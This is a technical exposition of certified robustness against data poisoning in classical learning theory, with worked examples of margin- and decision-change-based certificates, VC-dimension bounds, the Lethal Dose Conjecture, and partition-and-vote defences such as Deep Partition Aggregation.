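For any threshold above 2 and up to √6, the conflict graph of this training set is the original graph. The learner's output for a remote test point then determines the size of the smallest vertex cover. While some conflict remains, the closest opposite pair is at distance 2 and c_low is 1. The size of the smallest cover is the first budget at which c_low drops to 2/√6 (about 0.82) or lower.

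Blum and Saless illustrate the construction with the Petersen graph, which has 10 vertices and 15 edges. Its largest matching has 5 edges, but its smallest vertex cover has 6 vertices. A learner that used only matchings would therefore give 5 as the number of deletions needed, which is too low.

The hardness result concerns budgets that can grow with the data. For small budgets, a simple search works with any number of labels. It picks any conflict, tries deleting each of the two examples in turn, and continues until no conflicts remain or the budget runs out. With a budget of b, the search tries at most 2^b combinations for each candidate distance. That limit is 1,024 for a budget of 10 and about 10³⁰ for a budget of 100.

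For larger budgets, a learner can use certificates that are valid but not optimal. Gottlieb and colleagues speed up their method with a standard greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks a conflict and deletes both of its examples. The number of conflicts it picks is a lower limit on the deletions needed, and the number of examples it deletes is at most twice the minimum. A learner could use the lower limit to decide which rival labels are impossible and the number of deleted examples to calculate c_low. It would sometimes abstain where an optimal learner would not, but its certificates would be correct under the same assumptions.

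### One close pair anywhere

The tie at a budget of 0 in the four-point example follows a general rule. Let D be the distance between the closest two training examples with opposite labels. This pair caps the margin at D/2, whichever label the test point gets. If the test point is at least D away from every training example, neither label creates a closer pair, so both have complexity 2/D and the learner abstains. If some training example is closer than D, the learner certifies the label of the nearest example, unless the nearest examples of both labels are equally far away.

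A single pair can therefore prevent almost all certificates. Suppose two users receive nearly identical newsletters, 0.001 apart, and one marks theirs as spam while the other marks it as legitimate. At a budget of 0, the provider can certify an email only if it is less than 0.001 from some training email, even if it has nothing to do with newsletters. If there are 30 such pairs with no emails in common, each requires its own deletion, so the same limit applies at any budget below 30. With the local margin, these pairs affect only nearby test points.

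Collecting more clean data can make this worse. Suppose emails are spread uniformly over a square with sides of length 1, and a straight line through the middle separates spam from legitimate mail. Among n correctly labelled examples, the expected number of pairs with opposite labels closer than D is about (2/3)n²D³, so the closest such pair is typically about (1.5/n²)^(1/3) apart. With 1,000 examples this distance is about 0.011, and roughly a third of new emails lie that close to a training example. With a million, it is about 0.00011, and only about 4% do. The share falls because the distance between the closest opposite pair shrinks faster than the distance from a new email to its nearest training example.

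But if a gap separates the classes, so that no email falls within 0.05 of the line, emails from opposite classes are always at least 0.1 apart, however much data the provider collects. With 1,000 examples, a typical new email has about 35 neighbours within 0.1, enough for a budget of 10.

The general condition resembles the one for the local margin. Let D* be the smallest distance between two points with different true labels, among the clean examples and the test point. If an attacker can add b examples, the test point keeps a certificate with a true assumption if and only if at least b+1 clean examples are closer to it than D*. These examples all share the test point's true label, and the learner would have to delete all of them to accept another label.

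### How conflicts use up the budget

Distant conflicts can prevent certificates, but they can also help, as in the example with four points. Suppose the provider believes that at most 10 reports are corrupt and that emails with different true labels are always at least 0.5 apart. Far from the new message, there are six separate pairs of reports that have different labels but are less than 0.5 apart. At least one report in each pair must be corrupt, so at most four reports elsewhere are corrupt. Five spam reports within 0.5 of the new message are then enough to prove that it is spam, whereas the local margin would require eleven.

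This works only if the assumption is true. If the six pairs are borderline emails that users labelled correctly, the learner blames the attacker for six corruptions that never happened. The attacker may then have enough budget left to produce all five spam reports.

With the global margin, the provider must count every added example in the budget, even those with correct labels, because leaving them out can lead to a false certificate. The local margin and the number of decision changes don't have this problem. Suppose the true boundary is at 0, the clean examples are a positive at 5 and a negative at −5, and the test point is at 1, so its true label is "+". The attacker adds an example at −0.1 with its correct label, "−". At a budget of 0, the learner returns "−" with levels 0.5 and 1.82. The true rule has a margin of 1 over the clean examples and the test point, so its complexity is 1,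 which is below 1.82. The certified label is wrong even though every observed label is correct.

The same algorithm works against attackers who replace examples or flip labels. Removing examples from a set never lowers its smallest margin, so the clean examples that survive the attack have at least the margin the user assumed for the whole clean set. Deleting at most b observed examples leaves exactly these survivors. The certificate stays valid, but it may be more cautious than necessary because the learner ignores what it could infer about the missing or relabelled examples.

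### Counting the test point

An ordinary support vector machine measures its margin only on the training examples. The global margin also includes the test point. This idea has a precedent in Vapnik's work on transduction, which means predicting the labels of given inputs without first looking for a general rule. A transductive support vector machine receives the unlabelled test points together with the training data, then chooses their labels and a flat boundary to make the margin over all the points as large as possible.

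*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013; first presented in 1998) applies a modified support vector machine to a single new example. The method returns a prediction and a measure of the evidence for it, which is also the aim of a certificate. However, like structural risk minimisation, it assumes independent random examples, so it does not allow for poisoning.

The possible labellings of given points can also be ranked by the volume each takes up in the space of classifiers, instead of by margin. In *Large Margin vs. Large Volume in Transductive Learning*, El-Yaniv, Pechyony and Vapnik (2008) prefer the labelling with the largest volume. They derive a bound on the test error and compare their algorithm with the transductive support vector machine on 31 datasets.

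Blum and Saless count only the test point they want to certify. Including other unlabelled inputs could allow a certificate to rely on a weaker assumption. Suppose there is a spam report at 0, a legitimate email at 10 and a new message at 4. At a budget of 0, the learner certifies "spam" if emails with different true labels are always more than 4 apart. Now add unlabelled emails at 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the assumption covers them too. If the new message were legitimate, the label would have to change between two neighbouring emails from 0 to 4, which are only 1 apart. The learner therefore only needs to assume that emails with different true labels are more than 1 apart.

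An attacker could exploit this by sending emails, without forging any labels. Suppose the new message at 4 is spam and the three unlabelled emails are absent. The attacker sends legitimate emails that land at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which connect the new message to the legitimate email at 10 in steps of 1. The learner then certifies "legitimate" on the assumption that emails with different true labels are more than 1 apart. The certificate is wrong, even though the assumption holds among the original emails and the new message, where the closest two with different true labels are 6 apart. A provider that used unlabelled emails in this way would need a separate budget for those that an attacker might have sent.

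## The three certificates on the same data

Ten training points on a line are enough to compare the three measures directly. The positive examples are at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, the negative ones are at 4, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the test point is at 4.4:

+ + + − [test] + + − − − −

The test point's nearest neighbour is negative, but the examples around that neighbour are all positive. The neighbour could be a real exception, or its label could be corrupt.

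### One test point at three budgets

At a budget of 0, a rule has to fit all ten examples. If it labels the test point "+", it changes its decision between 3 and 4, between 4 and 4.4, and between 6 and 9. If it labels the test point "−", the second change falls between 4.4 and 5 instead. Each label requires three changes, so a learner that counts changes abstains.

The nearest negative example is 0.4 from the test point and the nearest positive one is 0.6 away. The local-margin complexity is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 for "+" and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for "−". The closest training examples with opposite labels are 1 apart, so the test point creates a closer pair whichever label it gets. The global-margin complexity is therefore 2/0.4 = 5 for "+" and 2/0.6 = 3.33 for "−". Both margins give "−" because it has the lower complexity.

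With a budget of 1, a rule that labels the test point "+" can misclassify the example at 4 and then needs only the change between 6 and 9. A rule that labels it "−" still needs three changes, because one mistake cannot remove all the positive examples on either side. For the local margin, the second-nearest negative example is at 9, a distance of 4.6, so the complexity for "+" is 0.22. The second-nearest positive example is at 3, a distance of 1.4, so the complexity for "−" is 0.71. For the global margin, the best deletion for "+" is the example at 4, which leaves 6 and 9 as the closest pair with opposite labels and gives a complexity of 2/3. The best deletion for "−" is the example at 5, but 3 and 4 are still only 1 apart, so the complexity is 2.

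With a budget of 2, a rule can change once between 3 and 4 and misclassify the examples at 5 and 6, so both labels now need one change. The third-nearest negative example is 5.6 away and the third-nearest positive example is 1.6 away, which gives local-margin complexities of 0.18 and 0.63. For the global margin, if the test point is positive, deleting the examples at 4 and 6 leaves a closest pair 4 apart. If it is negative, deleting the examples at 3 and 5 leaves the test point and the example at 6 as the closest pair, 1.6 apart.

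| Budget | Decision changes | Local margin | Global margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | abstain (tie at 3) | −, [1.67, 2.5) | −, [3.33, 5) |
| 1 | +, [1, 3) | +, [0.22, 0.71) | +, [0.67, 2) |
| 2 | abstain (tie at 1) | +, [0.18, 0.63) | +, [0.5, 1.25) |

The ties under the decision-change measure continue at every larger budget, so this measure certifies the test point only at a budget of 1.

### One disputed label

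At a budget of 1, all three measures give "+". If at most one example is corrupt, the label is correct under any one of these beliefs:

- The true rule has fewer than three changes anywhere on the line.
- The true boundary is more than 1.4 away from the test point.
- The true boundary is more than 0.5 away from the test point and from every clean example.

Each belief implies that the example at 4 is the corrupt one. If its negative label were genuine, the rule would have to change three times, once on each side of 4 and again between 6 and 9, which is more than the first belief allows. The second belief puts 3, 4 and 5 on the same side of the boundary, so either the label at 4 is false or the other two are, and the budget allows only one false label. Under the third belief, the example at 4 conflicts with both 3 and 5, and only removing it resolves both conflicts.

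An expert who re-examines that single label can therefore test all three beliefs. If the label turns out to be genuine and at most one of the others is corrupt, all three beliefs are false. The number of changes ties at 3, and both margins now give "−", with levels [0.71, 2.5) and [2, 5).

If the label turns out to be false, it uses up the budget, so the other nine labels must be genuine. Certifying the label "+" then requires a local margin above 0.6 instead of 1.4, or a global margin above 0.3 instead of 0.5. The limit on the number of changes stays the same. Checking one well-chosen label can therefore help certification more than collecting many unchecked ones.

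### Evidence for each belief

Without such a check, the user needs evidence from outside the training data. Evidence about the number of changes would usually come from knowing how the labels arise. If a blood value is harmful when it is too low or too high, the true rule has two changes, and no attacker can alter that by poisoning records. For the length of an email, we have no comparable reason to expect two changes rather than four.

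A belief about the local margin can cover only part of the range. A doctor may know that no plausible cut-off lies between 3.0 and 5.8 without knowing how many cut-offs there are elsewhere. The budget can also cover only part of the data, because the proof needs just one genuine label among the b+1 nearest examples with the predicted label. Here it is enough that at most one of the labels at 3, 4 and 5 is false, even if the labels at 10 and 12 are corrupt.

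For the global margin, a user can measure how far apart the classes are in data with trusted labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues did this for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value between two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, every training image was at least 0.212 from any training image of another class, and every test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class.

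If a new image comes from the same source as CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the chance that it is closer to another class than all of them is about 1 in 10,000. This is good evidence about a random image, but not about one an attacker has picked. Yang and colleagues also caution that the classes may get closer together in the limit of infinite data.

Even with a well-supported margin, the learner may certify very few predictions, because it also needs b+1 clean examples with the test point's label within that distance. Two photographs of different dogs will usually differ by more than 0.22 in at least one pixel, so few new images are likely to have even one such neighbour.

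The evidence from tabular data is more mixed. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) examined 13 datasets with features scaled from 0 to 1. For each, they computed the smallest share of examples that must be removed so that no two examples with different labels are almost identical. This share is also the smallest budget at which the global margin rises noticeably above zero.

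Eight datasets needed no removals. One was Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, but its closest spam and legitimate emails are only 0.000063 apart. At a budget of 0, a provider with this training set could certify only emails less than 0.000063 from one in the set.

Adult is a dataset of 32,561 census records whose features are all yes-or-no. Many people in it have identical features but different labels, so every rule gets at least about 3,900 examples wrong. About 12% of the examples therefore have to be removed, and assuming a smaller budget would be false under any complexity measure.

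Curated image datasets have far fewer contradictions. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 4 duplicate images with different labels among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet-1K and none in CIFAR-10. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Yang and colleagues found one duplicate with two labels and one very noisy image. Removing three of the 73,257 examples raised the smallest distance between classes to 0.094.

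### When one measure certifies more than another

Some measures can be ranked by how much they certify. If measure A gives every classifier at least as high a complexity as measure B does, then at the same budget and the same level c, A certifies every test point that B certifies, with the same label. The only exception is when no classifier within the budget has complexity at most c under A.

To prove this, take a test point x. Any classifier with complexity at most c under A also has complexity at most c under B, so A's candidates at x are a subset of B's. If all of B's candidates give x the same label, all of A's do too. As long as A has at least one candidate, the optimal learner certifies x.

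The extra certificates come from a stronger assumption. If the target function has complexity at most c under A, it also has complexity at most c under B, but the reverse may be false.

The global margin is the smallest of several local margins, including the one at the test point, so it never exceeds that local margin. Its complexity is therefore never lower than the local margin's. The table shows which test points each assumption certifies with the ten training examples and a budget of 1, ignoring end points and isolated points.

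| Assumption about the true rule | Certified "+" | Certified "−" |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of at least 1 at the test point | 1 to 3, 5 to 6 | 9 to 12 |
| Margin of at least 1 at the test point and every clean example | −1 to 7 | 8 to 14 |
| At most one decision change | everything up to 6 | everything from 9 |
| At most two decision changes | 1 to 6 | 9 to 12 |

The first two assumptions both set the level at 1. The local margin certifies a total length of 6. The global margin certifies a total length of 14, which includes everything the local margin certifies. For a test point between 7 and 8, no rule satisfies the global assumption, because the point is less than 2 away from examples of both labels. If a real input fell there, the user would learn that the assumption or the budget was wrong.

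The exception for empty sets of candidates also matters at 4.4. At level 0.5, the local margin certifies "+", but the global margin certifies nothing because its simplest rule has complexity 0.67.

The same argument applies to polynomial degree and decision changes. On a line, the degree is never lower than the number of changes, so using degree certifies at least as many points as using changes at the same level. The two measures give the same certificates on a line, as explained in the section on decision changes.

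With many features, the order can reverse. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) considers rules that depend only on how many of n yes-or-no features are present. It proves that the lowest degree of a polynomial in the n features that reproduces such a rule equals the number of times the label changes as the count rises from 0 to n. Averaging the polynomial over all orderings of the features gives a polynomial in the count, of no higher degree, that must have a root at each label change.

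A provider could count how many of 20 suspicious words an email contains and measure a rule's complexity by how many times its prediction changes as this count increases. Any rule that depends on anything else would get infinite complexity. This measure is never lower than polynomial degree in the 20 features, so at any complexity level where it has candidate rules, it certifies at least as many emails as degree does. But the provider has to assume that only the count matters.

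### Levels without a common unit

Decision changes and margins have no such order. A rule with a single boundary 0.01 away from the test point has one change, but its local-margin complexity is 100. A rule that divides the line into 100 stripes, each 10 units wide, has 99 changes, but its local-margin complexity is 0.2 at a test point in the middle of an inner stripe.

The numbers also have different units. If the inputs are distances in kilometres, converting them to metres divides every margin complexity by 1,000 but does not affect the number of decision changes. The range from 1 to 3 for decision changes therefore cannot be called wider or safer than the range from 0.22 to 0.71 for the local margin.

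Taking the ratio of c_high to c_low removes the units but does not solve the problem. Defining the local-margin complexity as 1/r² instead of 1/r would square every ratio, although the learner would certify the same points under the same beliefs about the boundary.

Even for the two margins, which share a unit, the ranking holds only when their levels are equal. At a budget of 1, the learner certifies "+" at 4.4 if the local margin is above 1.4 or if the global margin is above 0.5. Neither condition implies the other, because the first requires more room around one point, while the second also restricts the boundary near every clean example. To decide which is more plausible, the user has to work out what each level implies about the true rule.

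### Choosing a measure after seeing its verdict

If the test point moves to 7 and the budget is 2, the number of decision changes is 1 for both labels, a tie. The local margin gives "−" with levels [0.25, 0.33), so the label is correct if the true boundary is more than 3 away from the test point. The global margin gives "+" with levels [0.67, 1), so the label is correct if the true boundary is more than 1 away from the test point and every clean example.

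Both certificates are valid proofs, but their assumptions cannot all be true. One of the beliefs about the boundary is false, or more than two examples are corrupt. A user who runs both methods and keeps the answer they prefer can get a certificate for either label.

Choosing only the level afterwards is less risky, because a user who believes the true rule has at most two changes also believes it has at most four. Switching from the local to the global margin replaces one belief with another that may have no support. If the user adopts the new belief only because it produces a certificate, the certificate gives no reason to trust the label.

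Suppose a provider has grounds for three beliefs, one for each measure. If it trusts a label whenever at least one measure certifies it, all three beliefs must be true to guarantee every trusted label. With a single measure fixed in advance, only the belief for that measure would have to be true. If the provider instead trusts only labels that all three measures certify, one true belief is enough, even if the provider does not know which one it is. With a budget of 1, all three measures certify "+" at 4.4.

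A provider that is confident in several beliefs can combine them into one assumption and certify points that it couldn't certify from any one of them. Suppose the test point is again at 4.4 and the budget is 2. The provider can't certify "+" just by believing that the true rule has at most one change, because a rule that changes between 3 and 4 labels the test point "−" within the budget. It also can't do so just by believing that the boundary is at least 1.5 away, because a rule can label everything between 2.8 and 6 "−" and misclassify only 3 and 5. But a rule that satisfies both beliefs and labels the test point "−" must misclassify 3, 5 and 6, which exceeds the budget, so the provider can certify "+".

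In statistics, choosing among methods after seeing their output can invalidate their guarantees. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing the smallest of several valid sets generally breaks this guarantee. In an extreme example with 20 methods, one method picked at random for each input returns an empty set, and the others return every possible label. Each method includes the true label 95% of the time, but the smallest set is always empty, so it never contains the true label.

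Structural risk minimisation has a related restriction, in that the user has to weight the classes before seeing the data, as *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) points out. With correctness certificates, the drawback of choosing after seeing the data appears in the beliefs instead.

Even when the user fixes the local margin in advance, wrong labels can be more common among the certified messages than among all messages. If 20 of 1,000 messages lie closer to the true boundary than the provider assumes, and the budget is large enough, at most 2% of all messages get a wrong trusted label. But if the learner certifies only 200 messages, all 20 could be among them, and up to 10% of the trusted labels could be wrong.

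*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes the same effect in conformal prediction. A set that lists every label always contains the true one, so errors occur only in the informative sets. A provider should therefore estimate what share of the messages it would certify lie near the boundary, not the share among all incoming mail.

### The measures side by side

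| | Decision changes | Local margin | Global margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | values in order, without distances | any inputs with a distance | any inputs with a distance; the usual formula also needs midpoints |
| Dependence on dimension | one dimension only | data needed can grow exponentially with dimension | data needed can grow exponentially with dimension |
| Number of labels | any | any | two; NP-hard for three or more |
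| Work per query | a binary search and about b steps | distances to all training examples | distances to all training examples, then matching updates for each candidate margin |
| Known bound on the certified region | order (b+1)c/ε clean examples, up to logarithms, certify all but ε of inputs | the cell-counting bound, for points far enough from the boundary | the cell-counting bound, if a gap separates the classes |
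| Typical failure | the user is slightly wrong about the number of changes | the test point is near the boundary, or the distance is misleading | two close examples have opposite labels |

Blum and Saless bound the size of the certified region only for decision changes. The cell-counting bound for the local margin also applies to the global margin if inputs with different true labels are always farther apart than the side length ρ of a cell. This assumption rules out points near the boundary, so the bound needs no exception for them.

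The local margin handles any number of labels efficiently, but it may still be a poor measure for some problems with many labels. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (2026) studies learners that score each rule at the test point and predict with the lowest-scoring rule that fits the data. The local-margin learner has this form when the budget is 0.

The paper constructs a set of rules that some algorithm can learn but no learner of this form can, whatever score it uses. This result is about accuracy, but it also has a consequence for certificates. Whenever the lowest-scoring rule gives a wrong label on clean data, the learner either abstains or relies on a false assumption about the true rule's complexity. For such a set of rules, no score that depends only on the rule and the test point can avoid this.

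The typical failures also depend on where the test point is. At −5, far to the left of the ten examples, all the nearest training points are positive. With a budget of 0, decision changes certify "+" if the true rule has exactly three changes. The local margin certifies the same label only if the true boundary is more than 6 units away. The global margin gives no certificate, because the examples at 3, 4 and 5 limit it to 0.5 whichever label the test point gets.

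## How much poisoning any certificate can survive

Decision changes and margins measure the complexity of a single rule. Learning theory also measures the complexity of a whole class of rules by its VC dimension D, which limits how much poisoning any learner can withstand. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of the points, it contains a rule that gives those labels. D is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

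For rules on a line whose decision changes at most c times, D = c + 1. Any labelling of c + 1 points changes at most c times from left to right, so some rule in the class fits it. An alternating labelling of c + 2 points changes c + 1 times, so no rule in the class fits it.

Shattering matters for poisoning because the labels of all but one point in a shattered set give no information about the label of the remaining point. If an attacker corrupts every training example at that point, the learner can only guess its label.

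### When the poisoned share vanishes

Gao and colleagues asked when a learner facing targeted poisoning can still reach an arbitrarily low error rate, given enough data and a class that contains a perfect rule. They proved that every class learnable from clean data stays learnable if the poisoning budget b grows more slowly than the number of examples m.

The learner divides the m training examples into √(bm) blocks of √(m/b) examples, where b is the number of examples the attacker can corrupt. It trains a classifier on each block and takes a majority vote. A corrupt example affects only the block that contains it. With a million examples and a budget of 100, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 examples, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of them. If m grows faster than b, the blocks get larger and the attacker can affect a smaller share of them. But if b is always 1% of m, each block has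 ten examples no matter how much data the provider collects.

If the attacker cannot see the learner's random choices, the learner can train a single classifier on a random sample of √(m/b) examples instead of taking a vote. In the same case of a million examples, it draws 100, and the chance that any of them is corrupt is at most 1%. This method also returns a classifier from the original class, whereas a majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not linear. However, it provides no certificate, and an attacker who knows which 100 examples the learner will draw can corrupt exactly those.

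### When the poisoned share is fixed

Gao and colleagues also showed how an attack can succeed when b is a fixed share of m. Suppose spam lies on one circle in three-dimensional space and legitimate mail on a parallel circle of the same size, with the origin halfway between them. A plane through the origin separates the two. To attack one message, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the arc of the other circle directly opposite it through the origin. A tilted plane through the origin now fits all the labels, so the poisoned data look like clean data from a different true rule. A learner that can learn this other rule from clean data will give the target message the wrong label.

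The same attack works on every message, and the arcs can be made short enough to fit the budget. The attack therefore brings the error rate of any learner that can learn linear classifiers from clean data close to 100% once the training set is large enough, even if the poisoned share is fixed and very small.

Robust learning is still possible despite this result, because a learner can give up some accuracy on clean data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the attacker replaces a share η of the examples, the best achievable error rate is of order Dη. The paper's learner also takes a vote, but its blocks always have about 1/(7η) examples, which is about 143 with 0.1% poisoning. A block this small rarely includes an example from an arc that holds 0.03% of the data, so flipping the arc's labels changes few votes. For the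 same reason, the learner may miss a genuine exception of that size, even with unlimited clean data.

The proof that the error rate is at most 42Dη takes four steps:

1. There are about 7ηm blocks, and the attacker can replace at most ηm examples. Allowing for rounding, it reaches at most a sixth of the blocks.
2. A known algorithm has an average error rate of at most D/(k+1) after training on k clean examples. A classifier trained on a clean block is therefore wrong about a random test point with probability at most 7Dη.
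3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the classifiers are wrong before the attack is at most 6 × 7Dη = 42Dη.
4. Otherwise, fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the majority is right.

Hanneke and colleagues prove the lower bound using a shattered set in which all but one of the points are rare, with probability η/2 each. A rare point appears ηm/2 times in the training set on average, so at least half the time the attacker can relabel every copy, and the learner has to guess the point's label. The learner's error rate is therefore at least Dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, even if it uses randomness that the attacker cannot see. For rules with at most four decision changes and 0.1% poisoning, the lower bound is 0.016% and the upper bound is 21%. Finding the exact constant is an open problem.

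### Certificates at the same rate

The sample bound for decision changes has the same form. Solving it for ε shows that if an attacker adds b examples, at most about 4cb/m of new inputs are left uncertified, up to logarithms. If the attacker replaces examples, the share is about 8cb/m. Since D = c + 1 and η = b/m, both are of order Dη. With four changes and 0.1% replacement, the learner fails to certify at most about 3.2% of inputs. For this measure, if a user knows c and has enough data between the changes, the share of inputs without a proof of correctness is within a constant factor of the best worst-case error rate.

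The cell-counting bound for margins also has this form, with the number of cells in place of D. If inputs with different labels are always farther apart than the side length of a cell, two points in the same cell must have the same label. A shattered set therefore contains at most one point per cell.

For linear classifiers, certifying can be much harder than predicting. In the example with two circles, D is 3, so Hanneke and colleagues' learner is wrong on at most 126η of messages, or 12.6% at 0.1% poisoning. But a learner that certifies its predictions as correct has to abstain everywhere, because a slightly tilted boundary can always give the opposite label, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's two-arc example.

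How much poisoning a learner can survive depends heavily on the distribution of the inputs. Gao and colleagues showed that when the inputs are uniform over a sphere in d dimensions, a learner restricted to linear classifiers can succeed if and only if b√d/m tends to zero. This ratio is the same η√d that appeared in Balcan and colleagues' bound on the uncertified share.

### When no rule is perfect

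These results assume that some rule in the class is perfect on clean data. Without that assumption, a deterministic learner can do worse than guessing. Suppose users mark exactly half the copies of a newsletter as spam, and the learner has to predict whether the next copy will be marked. In a random sample of 10,000 copies, the number marked as spam typically differs from 5,000 by only about 50. An attacker who knows the next label can therefore make a majority vote wrong nearly every time by flipping about a hundred labels. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force it to make about twice as many errors as the best rule.

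Randomised learners can avoid this. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best achievable error rate exceeds that of the best rule by about √(Dη), up to logarithmic factors. With D = 4 and 1% poisoning, √(Dη) is 0.2, while Dη is 0.04.

The newsletter example shows where the square root comes from. The learner could draw a random threshold between 1/2 − √η and 1/2 + √η, and predict "spam" if the share of spam reports is above it. The attacker can move this share by at most η by flipping labels, so the attack works only if the threshold is within η of the clean share, which happens with probability at most 2η/(2√η) = √η. Without an attack, the random threshold lowers accuracy by at most about √η. A narrower range would reduce this loss but make attacks more likely to succeed.

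The attacker may even see the threshold before poisoning the data, as long as the true share of spam reports does not depend on the threshold. Chornomaz and colleagues prove more generally that for any learner that relies on secret randomness, another learner has the same guarantee even when the attacker sees its random choices.

Correctness certificates are of little use for such data, because half of the reports would count against the budget.

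### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Bounds based on the VC dimension concern average error rates under the worst distribution. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for each test point. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a point well, then no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than the order of N/n poisoned ones. For a point that needs 500 clean examples, a learner trained on 50,000 would tolerate at most on the order of 100. Beyond that, an attacker who inserts and removes examples could make the prediction no more likely to be correct than a random guess.

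The conjecture covers only "plausible" learners, because a constant learner, such as one that always predicts the negative class, would otherwise be a counterexample. Wang and colleagues exclude constant learners by requiring that predictions follow the training labels. In one of their examples, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must also swap the probabilities with which the learner predicts them. The definition of a plausible learner differs from task to task, so the conjecture is not a single precise statement about all learning problems.

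The main argument for it uses two distributions of labelled examples, U and V, for which the best prediction at the test point differs. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One can draw examples from U and V in pairs so that the two examples in a pair differ with probability only δ. This has two consequences:

- **Clean data:** n examples from U and n from V are identical with probability at least 1 − nδ. To tell the distributions apart reliably, a learner therefore needs at least the order of 1/δ examples.
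- **Poisoned data:** An attacker can replace each example from U with its partner from V. This changes δN examples on average, and the result looks exactly like clean data from V.

If about 1/δ clean examples are also enough, then n is of order 1/δ and the lethal dose is at most of order N/n, which is consistent with the conjecture.

In one of the three tasks Wang and colleagues work through, each of k classes corresponds to exactly one input. A learner needs on the order of k clean examples, and an attacker can defeat it by swapping two labels, which affects 2N/k of the N training examples on average. In another task, M inputs have unrelated labels that the learner can only memorise. It needs on the order of M clean examples, and an attacker can defeat it by removing all N/M copies of the target.

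The last task has k classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with unit variance around unknown centres. Let r be how much farther the test point is from the second-closest centre than from the closest one, and let Δ be the total variation distance between two such Gaussians with centres r apart. For small r, Δ is about 0.4r. Wang and colleagues prove that n is at least of order k/Δ and that the lethal dose is at most of order NΔ/k. These bounds match the conjecture only if on the order of k/Δ examples are also enough, which is not the case when r is small, because detecting a difference of r between two averages takes on the order of 1/r² examples per class.

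Noisy labels cause the same problem in a simpler setting. Suppose every training example is a copy of one newsletter, which 51% of users label as spam and the rest label as legitimate. A majority vote needs about 4,100 labels to return "spam" with 90% probability, so with a million labels, the conjecture would put the lethal dose on the order of 240. But spam labels outnumber legitimate ones by about 20,000, and an attacker would have to remove about that many to overturn the majority. An attacker who does this only half the time still reduces the learner to guessing, and removes 10,000 on average. The discrepancy grows as the split approaches 50%, so no constant factor can account for it. Unless majority voting counts as implausible, the conjecture must be restricted to problems with little noise. Nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation since 2022.

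Correctness certificates without noise fit the predicted rate. Suppose a share p of clean examples lies closer to a test point than the point's true margin. A learner needs about n = 1/p examples to get one that close. With N examples, about pN are that close, and the local-margin certificate still holds if the attacker replaces just under half of them, which is a budget of about N/(2n).

### Partition and vote

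Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced shortly before these results, is a practical version of the voting methods above. It works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of k partitions with a hash function, a fixed formula that depends only on the example itself. Inserting or removing an example then changes only one partition. If the learner instead cut the data into consecutive blocks, one insertion could shift every later example.
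2. Train a classifier on each partition with a deterministic procedure.
3. Predict the label with the most votes.
4. Work out the certificate from the lead over the runner-up, with the same formula as for nearest-neighbour voting. It covers a total number of insertions and removals equal to about half the lead.

With 250 partitions, each classifier trains on 200 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. If 150 classifiers vote for "cat" and 60 for "dog", the certificate covers a total of 45 insertions and removals. Replacing an image counts as one of each, so the certificate covers 22 replacements.

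Finite Aggregation, an extension by Wang and colleagues, divides the data into kd smaller parts and gives each part to d of kd classifiers, so each classifier still trains on about N/k examples. A poisoned example can now change d votes, but this is the same share of the total as before. The certificate can be stronger because it accounts for which classifiers share each part. When a poisoned example affects d classifiers, some of them may already vote against the leading label, so the attacker gains less from changing their votes.

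*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote-counting argument to graphs, where examples are connected rather than independent and one change may affect several classifiers. If a change can affect three classifiers, the certificate covers a third as many changes as it would if each could affect only one.

Using more partitions gives more votes but leaves each classifier with less data. If the conjecture is right, the best partition size is about n, and tolerating more poison requires a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images. With augmentation, classifiers needed only half the data to match the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. This allowed more partitions at the same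 accuracy, and the certified number of poisoned examples roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

Jia and colleagues' nearest-neighbour voting was an apparent exception, because it tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation in settings where low accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues put a similar nearest-neighbour classifier inside each partition and let it abstain when it found no close neighbours. The partitioned version was similarly robust, so the advantage had apparently come from a better notion of distance for small amounts of data.

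### Neural-network certificates in 2025 and 2026

The certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that a single poisoned example can change a classifier's vote, but it often takes more than one. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips each classifier can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would change the overall vote. Suppose ten classifiers vote 7 to 3 and a tie would go to the leader. The attacker has to change three votes, so the original certificate covers two flips. If changing each vote takes 20 flips, the improved certificate covers 59.

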